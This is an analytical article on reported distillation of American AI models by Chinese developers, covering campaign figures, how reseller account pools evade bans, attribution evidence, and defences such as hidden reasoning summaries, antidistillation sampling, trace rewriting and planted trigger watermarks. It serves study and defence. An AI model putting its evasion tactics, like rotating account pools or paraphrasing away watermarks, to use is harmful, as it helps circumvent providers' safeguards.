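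Journalists have also found some evidence. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. An earlier Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered military research. The most recent account, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, relies on unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter.

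| Date | Who reported it | What they reported | Scale given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI researchers, through media reports | DeepSeek used OpenAI models' outputs to train R1 | None |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and others distilled its models | None in Axios' account |
| 2026, before September | Google | Distillation threats to AI models | None in Anthropic's account |
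| February 23, 2026 | Anthropic | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts |
| April 2026 | White House | China-based campaigns to copy American models | "Industrial-scale" |
| June 10, 2026 | Anthropic, in its letter to senators | Alibaba distilled Claude from April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts |
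| July 2026 | White House | Moonshot distilled Fable | None in Axios' account |
| August 1, 2026 | Reuters | Chinese military researchers trained models on OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs | More than 80 papers and patents reviewed |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Seven Chinese companies distilled Claude or bought or collected its exchanges | Alibaba over 151 million exchanges and Moonshot over 23 million, May to July; DeepSeek over 12.1 million in 14 days; Zhipu over 3.4 million in 17 days; Xiaomi over 400,000 in 20 days |
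| September 8, 2026 | NSA, CISA and FBI | Six Chinese companies distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | "Billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" |
| November 17, 2026 | Reuters | Distillation of American models has spread from research into Chinese industry | More than 300 documents reviewed |
| December 2026 | The Information | Chinese developers are turning to Google's newest Gemini models | None |

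We can't add these figures up because Anthropic's June and September counts for Alibaba overlap in time, and the September counts cover periods from two weeks to three months.

### Why counting each account's requests isn't enough

The simplest way to find unauthorized distillation is to look for accounts that send an unusual number of requests. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how well this would work in several of the cases it has described.

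| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 45 | About 26 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |

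These are averages, so some accounts may have sent far more than others. The Zhipu figure also depends on the assumption that the accounts and exchanges belong to the same ten days, which Anthropic implies but doesn't state.

An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out among chat users. It stands out less among programmers, because a coding agent sends a request at each step and could plausibly make hundreds in a day. A provider could still examine its heaviest users, but that wouldn't find accounts sending fewer than six requests a day, which is ordinary use.

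A more sophisticated test of each account has a different problem, because reseller accounts are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 5,380 belong to a reseller, and its test correctly flags 90% of the reseller's accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It would flag about 4,800 of the reseller's accounts and 100,000 others, so more than 95% of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary customers. Banning them all would badly hurt the provider's business, and asking all their owners for a passport wouldn't be much better.

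The provider therefore has to look for connections between accounts. Suppose one account in a thousand uses a certain unusual payment method, and one in a thousand connects through a certain hosting company. If the two traits are unrelated, about ten of the 10 million accounts should have both. If 5,000 do, the same organisation probably controls most of them. Some traits occur together for innocent reasons, so the provider needs to find several shared traits before it can be confident.

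In February, Anthropic reported that accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods, followed identical patterns and sent requests at coordinated times. The text of the requests can also connect accounts. Anthropic described a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless on its own but suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

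Searching for repeated text wouldn't help much in detecting the requests that Moonshot allegedly forwarded, because real people wrote them about whatever they were working on. The provider would have to rely mostly on how the accounts were created, paid for and operated. Large businesses make this harder, since thousands of employees may share a network, a payment method and the same software. If the provider mistakes such a business for a reseller, it cuts off the whole company.

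Anthropic says it now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, instead of banning each one individually. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with unusually high usage. Both should help with accounts like Alibaba's on its busiest day. Comparing information across model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell many models is the more useful recommendation for thinly spread traffic, since each may see only a small part of a campaign.

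### Where the traffic goes after a ban

Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, and says Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A large reseller can spread the cost of replacing banned accounts across many customers, so a ban hurts each customer less than if it had to find new accounts itself.

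Developers can also switch to a different teacher model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity work from Fable, then turned to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The reported rush to Gemini may be the same thing on a larger scale. According to The Information, Chinese developers turned to Google after Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) summarises the report, labels it a rumour because its sources are unnamed, and adds that Google DeepMind is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures. If the report is right, the crackdowns made Claude and GPT more expensive or less reliable to distil, but they also moved some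 of the demand to another strong teacher. That helps Anthropic and OpenAI much more than it helps a government trying to slow Chinese developers down.

Anthropic's most restricted models seem to have fared better. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use, though some attempts may have gone unnoticed. It's easier to keep track of a short list of approved customers than to keep a few unwelcome ones out of a service open to the public.

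### Evidence that outsiders can't inspect

Anthropic said in February that it had identified the companies behind the three campaigns "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers, matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans.

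This evidence would be strong if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records. Its September report lists web domains and an internet address connected with a network of fraudulent dating apps, so other companies can look for them. It lists nothing similar for the distillation cases. Anthropic may not want to show the laboratories how it caught them, and the requests contain customers' private information. An outside auditor could still inspect the records confidentially and publish only a judgement on the attribution.

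Anthropic also stands to gain if its accusations are believed, because it competes with the developers it accuses and already supported restricting China's access to advanced chips. Its February post argued that distillation strengthens the case for those restrictions. These interests are a reason to ask for better evidence, but not to assume that the accusations are false.

The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu) of distillation. Anthropic's September report names the same companies except StepFun, and also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies list Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's models among the teachers too, so they presumably had information from outside Anthropic. But *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, points out that the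 agencies provided no evidence.

Reuters' documents are easier to check because many of them are public and the Chinese researchers wrote them. AsiaOne reports that in a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had GPT-4o mini translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers including some from the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to train a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

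These papers show that Chinese developers trained models on the outputs of American ones. They don't confirm the reported secret campaigns, because the researchers published their methods. The Shanghai project's 10,750 examples are also far fewer than the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

The documents also help in assessing the three agencies' claim that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Reuters found that Chinese policy encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through the economy, including in guidance on AI in manufacturing that eight Chinese government agencies issued in January 2026. Reuters didn't find instructions to distil American models. The Chinese government could have promoted distillation, a standard technique, without knowing whose outputs a particular company used.

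### Problems with the advisory's lists

The advisory lists American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of the listed models didn't exist when DeepSeek first released V3 and R1, but DeepSeek has published later versions of both, and the agencies may have meant those.

| DeepSeek model | Released | Teachers on the list that were available by then |
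|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Also Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4 and previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Also Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Also Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

(The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI has sold more than one model that those names could refer to.)

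Later versions would explain most of the listed teachers but not the dates. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, so DeepSeek can't have distilled it by the middle of the year, and either the period or the list is wrong. The mistake may be minor, and the agencies may have good evidence about the later models. But at most a few of the listed teachers could have contributed to the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

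The skills on the list are also a poor match for R1. The agencies accuse DeepSeek of targeting reasoning, but the specific skills they name include legal work, question answering and creative writing, not the mathematics and competition programming for which R1 was best known.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, disabled it for everyone on June 12 and began restoring it on July 1. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so it had less than four weeks to collect Fable's text. That is enough time for a late round of fine-tuning, which can take days or less, but not to build the whole model around Fable's outputs.

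Anthropic's account of Moonshot also differs from the government's. Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases in its September report involved Fable or the Mythos models, and it describes Zhipu's failed attempt on Fable. It mentions Opus models in Moonshot's case. The government may know about requests that reached Fable by another route, but this is not clear from either document.

The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. That model is open-weight, so Moonshot didn't need a reseller or a false account to use it. The agencies therefore seem to have listed every American model whose outputs they thought Moonshot had used, whether or not access was restricted. The length of the list doesn't measure how much Moonshot took without permission.

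### What an exchange count leaves out

Even an accurate count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model learned. In an agent task, one exchange may be a single step, such as opening a file, so a finished piece of work can take dozens. Some exchanges never become training examples. Anthropic says Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period and used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build the software in which it trains its models.

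Some of this work is consistent with text-only methods that require more than copied solutions. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against marking schemes. Other requests were for new training tasks. Grades and tasks can help train a student model, but one such exchange isn't equivalent to one reasoning trace.

Small campaigns may also matter more than their size suggests. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February, compared with over 13 million to MiniMax. But Muennighoff and colleagues nearly doubled a student model's AIME score with 1,000 solutions, and DeepSeek trained its R1 students on about 800,000 examples. A campaign's value depends on which problems the developer sends, which answers it keeps and what the student already knows.

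Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can significantly improve a model's performance on programming, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The published experiments make this plausible. The company gives no scores, so we don't know how much of any Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

### How much distillation explains

The US government makes the strongest claim about how much the accused companies rely on distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Anthropic says, somewhat more cautiously, that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on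 capabilities extracted from American models.

The number of requests alone can't support the government's conclusion, because a company might send millions for a modest gain if they cost little compared with its other spending. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the data that the company distilled. But a dataset the size of the one used to train the R1 students would cost only about $172,000 at Fable 5.2's price. The company saves more by not having to work out how to produce such data, but that saving is much harder to estimate.

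AsiaOne reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed the official's view, describing distillation as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Their account fits the experiments on distillation better, since what a student model gains from a teacher depends heavily on the student's own pre-training. But both people are anonymous, as is the official.

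China's government rejects the accusations. In July 2026, its Ministry of Commerce argued in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* that they lacked evidence and a legal basis. The ministry also said the United States had ignored the very short interval between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones. This is a fair argument about pre-training, which takes weeks or months, but a much weaker one about fine-tuning.

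The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. It named none, but one example is Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab trained using data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had published that model's weights, though, while Anthropic sells access to Claude and bans customers from China. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* considers the evasion of access controls a real distinction, but a narrower one than the American framing suggests. It also notes that Chinese models have been undercutting American ones on price, so an official claim that theft made this possible could affect which products customers buy.

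Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no concrete commitments. Chen and Li report that after the September advisory, the commerce ministry again called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them.

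The accused companies have said less. Moonshot denied developing Kimi K3 through distillation and credited its own advances, according to AskFuzz's summary of a Reuters report. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to reporters' questions about Anthropic's June letter, Euronext reported.

DeepSeek has given the most detailed answer, although only about R1. Scientific American reports that during the peer review of DeepSeek's Nature paper in 2025, its researchers said R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, describes how they made the examples that started R1's training. They had R1-Zero, a model that had learned without worked solutions, solve thousands of problems. They then kept solutions with correct answers and a readable format, and used people and DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite them.

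Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called DeepSeek's denial that it had trained R1 on OpenAI's examples "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the R1 paper, couldn't be completely sure the denial was true, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method showed that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed those examples. These attempts are better evidence than either side's assurances because other laboratories tried the method themselves.

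DeepSeek's denial, however, covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it doesn't rule out text from Claude or Gemini. Some of OpenAI's text also reached DeepSeek's base model through the web, though Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it did not deliberately use synthetic data in pre-training or "intentionally" include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase. DeepSeek didn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't check how much got in by accident.

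For the original R1, DeepSeek's explanation seems more likely than the claim that distillation was the core of its success. DeepSeek has described a method that works, whereas most of the teacher models on the government's list came out too late to have been used for R1. We can infer little from this about the models that DeepSeek and others released in 2026, after they had much stronger American models to learn from and, if Anthropic is right, far larger collections of those models' outputs.

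ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, is an imperfect comparison. Its founder forbade researchers to distil rivals' models in 2023, according to Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026), and Anthropic hasn't accused the company of distilling Claude. Other developers' models have since overtaken ByteDance's best ones. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company accepted slower progress as a result of the policy.

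The comparison suggests that distillation helped ByteDance's much smaller competitors, since a company with ByteDance's resources might otherwise have been expected to stay ahead of them. But those competitors may also have had better researchers or made better technical choices, and nobody outside ByteDance knows how strictly it enforced the ban. The comparison also doesn't show whether distillation saved them a few weeks or a year.

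## Hiding, altering and marking a model's outputs

A provider that can't keep out every unwelcome customer can change what it sends to all its customers. It can withhold the reasoning trace, alter the text so that a student model learns less from it, or plant a mark that later shows up in any student trained on it. These measures also affect the many customers who have no plans to train a model.

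### Summaries in place of traces

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide the full traces of their reasoning models and return a summary with the answer. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compares summaries from one model per company and finds that they differ in style.

| Model | What an API customer sees |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | The answer and a summary, the wordiest of the three |
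| Gemini Flash 3.6 (Google) | The answer and a conversational summary with frequent checks of the work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | The answer and a summary, the most concise of the three |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | The answer and the full trace |

A summary leaves out most of what makes a trace a good training example. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that a typical summary from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had about 592 tokens and that the hidden trace was about 4.2 times as long. They could compare the lengths because OpenAI's API reports the number of reasoning tokens for billing. In one of their examples, a vector problem, the summary listed the steps the model would take without carrying any of them out. The only working the customer got was a short derivation in the answer.

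Anthropic goes further with Fable 5. An AI agent writes short notes between its actions, for instance to explain why it is about to open a file, and these notes reveal some of its reasoning. According to the technology blog ai.rud.is (2026), which summarised Anthropic's August risk report, a smaller Claude model replaces every note of 50 to 500 tokens with a shorter paraphrase. Anthropic tested its defences by fine-tuning base models on real transcripts. The defences clearly reduced these student models' gains in agentic programming and cybersecurity, but the results in biology were mixed. In the report, Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

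Anthropic also encrypts Claude's reasoning. With Fable 5.1, it introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the earlier part of a conversation once Claude has reasoned about it.

Hiding a model's reasoning still gives only partial protection. Research published in 2026 found that developers can get useful training data without the displayed trace, and Anthropic reported in September that some of the laboratories it accuses had obtained Claude's reasoning despite its protective measures.

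### How antidistillation sampling works

Anti-distillation methods leave the text readable but try to make it worse training material. The best known is antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proposed in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). It changes how the software picks each of the teacher's tokens.

The provider doesn't know which student will train on its text, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It chooses a task that it wants students to do badly, such as solving mathematics problems, and measures the proxy's loss ℓ on that task. For each token *v* that the teacher could write next, the provider would like to know what would happen to this loss if the proxy took one small training step on *v*. If θ stands for the proxy's weights and *η* for the size of the step, the change is

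$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla_\theta \ln p_{\text{proxy}}(v)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

All the probabilities here depend on the text so far. A positive value means that learning to write *v* would make the proxy worse at mathematics, so the teacher should favour *v* if it is otherwise a reasonable choice.

Calculating this directly would take far too long, because the provider would have to train and test the proxy separately for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher wrote a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. For very small steps, the change divided by *η* approaches

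$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \ln p_{\text{proxy}}(v) \big\rangle$$

This product is the same whichever way round we read it. It gives the effect on the loss of making *v* more likely, and also the effect on the likelihood of *v* of making the loss higher. The second reading is much cheaper to compute. The provider works out once which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its loss, and saves a second copy of the proxy with that change of size *ε*. It then runs both copies on the text so far and compares their probabilities for every token at once:

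$$\hat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\ln p_{\text{worse}}(v) - \ln p_{\text{proxy}}(v)}{\varepsilon}$$

Tokens that the worse copy likes more than the original does get a positive score. The software adds this score to the teacher's own preference and picks the next token with probability

$$P(v) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\ln p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{T} + \lambda \hat{\Delta}(v)\right)$$

*T* is the usual temperature, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. At *λ* = 0 the teacher writes as normal.

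Suppose the teacher has established that two oranges cost $12 and is about to start its next sentence. For simplicity, it has three options, and *T* and *λ* are both 1.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Score | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Divide" | 0.60 | −1 | 0.29 |
| "So" | 0.38 | 0 | 0.51 |
| An irrelevant word | 0.02 | +2 | 0.20 |

Replacing "Divide" with "So" doesn't harm the reader. But the irrelevant word is now ten times as likely, and many such words will appear in a trace of several hundred tokens.

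Savani and colleagues tested the method with the 7-billion-parameter R1 student as the teacher. The proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the real student a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so the defence had to work on a student from a different family than the proxy. The student ended up less accurate than before distillation, while the teacher still got about 70% of problems right. Raising the temperature also makes text worse for training, but it had the same effect on the student only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

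A drop to 70% accuracy is still a large loss for this teacher, which solves about 90% of GSM8K's school-level word problems without the defence. The defence also degrades the traces. In *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found traces that switched languages partway through or contained meaningless fragments, sometimes followed by the correct answer.

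### Later ways of altering a trace

Several groups have since tried to keep the teacher's accuracy by letting it finish its solution before changing the text. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), a second model rewrites each finished trace. The researchers had a language model propose instructions for the rewriter, measured how much each one harmed a set of proxy students, and used the scores to get better proposals. The final instruction cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems.

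The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, corrected some of its mistakes. This gain is less impressive given that the rewriter has about 17 times as many parameters as the teacher, which was again the 7-billion-parameter R1 student. A frontier company protecting its best model has no better model to correct it with, and a weaker rewriter might introduce mistakes.

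*Answer-then-Edit* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no stronger model. A small model reduces the trace to a list of brief claims, noting which earlier claims each one depends on. A program merges some of these steps, and the teacher is told to turn the result back into dense, formal prose that leaves out intermediate working. The software copies the final answer unchanged, so the teacher's accuracy stays the same.

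They compared the method with antidistillation sampling and with DOGe, a 2025 method that retrains the teacher's last layer so that the teacher's text misleads student models. All three methods used the same 7-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives GSM8K scores for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student.

| Defence | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 66.3 |
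| Antidistillation sampling | 71.7 | 28.4 |
| DOGe | 91.8 | 61.9 |
| Skeleton editing | 90.7 | 19.0 |

Skeleton editing roughly doubles the time to produce an answer but is still faster than antidistillation sampling. An AI judge rated the edited traces at most 6.2% less natural than the originals, compared with 27% to 47% less natural for antidistillation sampling.

A trace can sound natural without being informative. When Li and colleagues used the bare skeleton alone, without merging or rewording it, the student's score fell from 66.3% to 44.3%. Much of the protection therefore comes from leaving out the working, as a summary does, and much of the rest comes from making what remains harder to follow. A customer who wants to check the solution also loses that information.

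Hartman and colleagues wanted changes that a distilling developer would find hard to notice, since developers can discard traces that look damaged. Their method, TARS, only deletes a few whole sentences. It uses the model's attention patterns to find sentences that the teacher's later reasoning keeps drawing on. It first removes those that plan, express doubt or check earlier work, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", because they contain no calculations that a reader would miss. The researchers tested it with teachers of 7 and 12 billion parameters and four students of 1 to 3 billion, and report that it consistently hindered the students without changing the teacher's answers.

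This seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' finding that small students learn better from traces without failed steps. The results may differ because Luo and colleagues removed the failed steps, whereas TARS can delete the sentence that identifies a mistake and leave the mistake in.

Dao and colleagues instead reduced the time and memory needed to alter tokens as the teacher writes. They trained a small add-on that adjusts the teacher's raw scores for each token. This training uses a proxy, but the model doesn't need one when it serves customers. In their tests, a batch of answers took 31.5 seconds, compared with 25.8 for the unprotected teacher and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling, which also needed nearly twice the memory. The gain in protection was much smaller. When the teacher scored 79% to 80% on GSM8K, the student scored 47.7% with their method and 50.8% with antidistillation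 sampling. Their traces were more fluent, but many from both methods contained flawed reasoning. When the researchers had 50 traces from each method checked, only 36 of theirs and 31 of the others were fully valid, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Students that adapt to the defence

Most of these experiments simulate a developer who trains on every altered trace equally and then stops. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tested a student that gives more weight to the traces that help it most. They also tested a defence that needs less compute, called product of experts, which blends the teacher's token probabilities with those of a small model. This lowers the probability of tokens that the teacher would choose much more often than the small model would.

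| Defence | Teacher on GSM8K (%) | Ordinary student (%) | Adapting student (%) | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

With antidistillation sampling, the teacher loses 5 points and an ordinary student loses 23, but a student that adapts loses only 5. The provider also pays for almost three times as much generation. Allouah and colleagues think a developer could recover even more of the lost performance, because their student made no new requests and left the text of the traces unchanged.

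Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens when the developer keeps training the student after distillation, as most serious developers would. They used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. The altered text held the students back immediately after distillation. After further training, however, the students from the two weaker settings almost caught up with one that learned from unaltered text, and they did better than a model given only the further training. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it also made the teacher's own solutions very poor. The researchers think even a 10% loss of accuracy would be too much for a commercial service.

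Nobody has published the same test for trace rewriting or skeleton editing, which damage students more and leave the teacher's answers intact. These methods may hold up better. Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing the rewritten traces made students even worse, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), whose method disrupts the style of the traces, found that simple paraphrasing didn't restore a student's GSM8K score. However, the paraphrasing programs in those tests date from 2021 and 2023, and frontier labs have much better ones.

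### From school mathematics to frontier services

The published results may not apply to a service such as Claude. The teachers mostly had 7 billion parameters and the students between 0.5 and 3 billion, while Alibaba or Moonshot would train models hundreds of times larger. Ma and colleagues found that stronger students lost more from altered traces. That would be encouraging for providers if it held for larger models, but the strongest student tested had only 3 billion parameters. A large student with good pre-training may need little from the traces beyond a cue to reason at length, and even altered traces might provide that.

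Tests on school mathematics also understate how hard it is to alter a model's outputs without making them less useful to customers. A GSM8K problem ends in a single number, so a provider can garble the working, keep the number and report no loss of accuracy. But a customer who asks for a computer program or a proof needs the working itself. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician who wants the steps of a proof and a developer collecting proofs for training may send the same request, and both lose any step the provider leaves out.

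The leading companies already hide their traces, so they can alter little else without changing the answers. They could still apply these methods to the summaries and to an agent's notes, and Anthropic's paraphrasing of Fable's notes is a step in that direction. The results from Anthropic's own transcripts are the closest thing to evidence from a frontier service, and they suggest that rewriting an agent's notes and hiding its trace can reduce what a student learns about programming. Anthropic doesn't claim that the reduction would persist if a developer were determined to get around these measures.

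Altering traces also doesn't stop a developer that uses the teacher only as a grader. A provider could give wrong grades on purpose, but honest businesses that use its model for grading would get them too.

### Marks that survive into a student

A provider that can't prevent distillation may still be able to prove that a student model learned from its outputs. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text, and a fingerprint is a feature that identifies a particular model, although researchers sometimes use the words interchangeably. Most watermarks are meant to show that an AI wrote a given text. To expose distillation, a watermark has to survive training, so that the student reproduces it in its own text.

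Some watermarks are statistical. The teacher uses a secret set of words slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student trained on enough of its text may do the same. Others train the student to give a planted response to a trigger. Ma and colleagues had their rewriter insert a secret trigger and target into 10% of the traces. A student trained on these traces learns to associate the two, so the provider can prompt a suspect model with the trigger and check whether it outputs the target.

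The comparison covered five methods using the same 7-billion-parameter teacher, whose accuracy without a watermark was 88.8%. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student when the provider asks it 20 questions. A false alarm means the test identified a model as a copy even though that model had not learned from the marked text.

| Method | Teacher's accuracy (%) | Copies detected (%) | False alarms (%) |
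|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with chosen synonyms | 88.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Hiding a wave pattern in the token probabilities (GINSEW) | 69.0 | 6 | 16 |
| Favouring a secret set of tokens (KGW) | 71.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Inserting a planted message directly (VIA) | 88.8 | 100 | 2 |
| Trace rewriting with a trigger | 91.0 | 100 | 2 |

The synonym method is useless here because it flags every model as a copy. The token-based method detected no copies with this student, but it detected 88% of them when the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The teacher was also built on a Qwen model, so this kind of mark may survive best when both models divide text into the same tokens. However, an unauthorized student usually comes from a different model family than its teacher.

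Trace rewriting did best overall. With five questions, it detected every copy of the 8-billion-parameter student without a false alarm, but only 55% of copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. With 20 questions, it detected 99% of the Llama copies. The mark also survived three attempts to remove it, including filtering and paraphrasing, and each attempt made the student worse at mathematics. In these tests, the developer didn't know what the mark was and had only one teacher. Developers who combine text from Claude, GPT and Gemini would dilute each company's mark by an unknown amount.

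Ma and colleagues describe the false alarm rate as essentially zero, but their experiment is too small to show that. Each figure comes from 100 repetitions with different questions, and even with no false alarms in 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%. They also tested only three innocent models. At the 2% rate in the table, a provider that checked 1,000 innocent models would wrongly accuse about 20. It could avoid most of these mistakes by planting several unrelated triggers and requiring a suspect to respond to all of them.

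Even a perfect test would show only that a model had trained on the teacher's text, not how its developer got it. The text may have come from a reseller's saved conversations or, as DeepSeek says happened with its base model, from ordinary web pages. Marking each account's outputs differently would help a provider trace the text to the account that requested it, but that account may belong to a reseller with no visible connection to the developer.

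A mark also comes too late to prevent distillation, as Li and colleagues note. The provider can test for it only after the student has been trained. If the developer has published the weights, the provider can test them easily, but people have already downloaded them. If the developer keeps the student for internal use, the provider may never be able to query it. A mark is still useful as evidence, perhaps in court, and it could have made the accusations of 2026 much easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic could have published a trigger for anyone to try on Kimi K3 or Qwen.

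### What honest users lose

A customer who can see the full trace can find the step where a solution went wrong. With only a summary, the customer has to trust that it includes the important steps and no invented ones. Hartman and colleagues cite research showing that summaries can fail in both ways. OpenAI's customers also pay for the hidden tokens. For GPT-5.4 mini, they pay for about four times as much reasoning text as the summary contains.

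Summaries also have some benefits for honest users. They are much quicker to read than traces, and Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries keep models from revealing passwords and other secrets that appear in their reasoning.

Safety researchers lose more than ordinary customers do when a provider hides or alters reasoning traces. The study that attributed an R1 student's refusals to the first sentence of its reasoning had to hold the trace fixed and run the model again, which was possible because the model was open-weight. Outsiders can't run that experiment on a model that returns only a summary. Altered traces could be worse than hidden ones, because a researcher might not know anything was missing. TARS first deletes the sentences in which a model notices its own mistakes, so someone studying how often this happens would get the wrong answer from the edited traces. A provider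 could give approved researchers the original traces, but it would then decide who may study its model.

Providers could limit these drawbacks by altering only the answers that go to suspicious accounts, as the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI suggests. To do this, they have to identify the right accounts. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from an industry group of leading AI developers, acknowledges that people may send the same kinds of request as distillers for harmless reasons. Some customers also distil with permission. OpenAI was offering distillation as a service through its API when Savani and colleagues wrote their paper.

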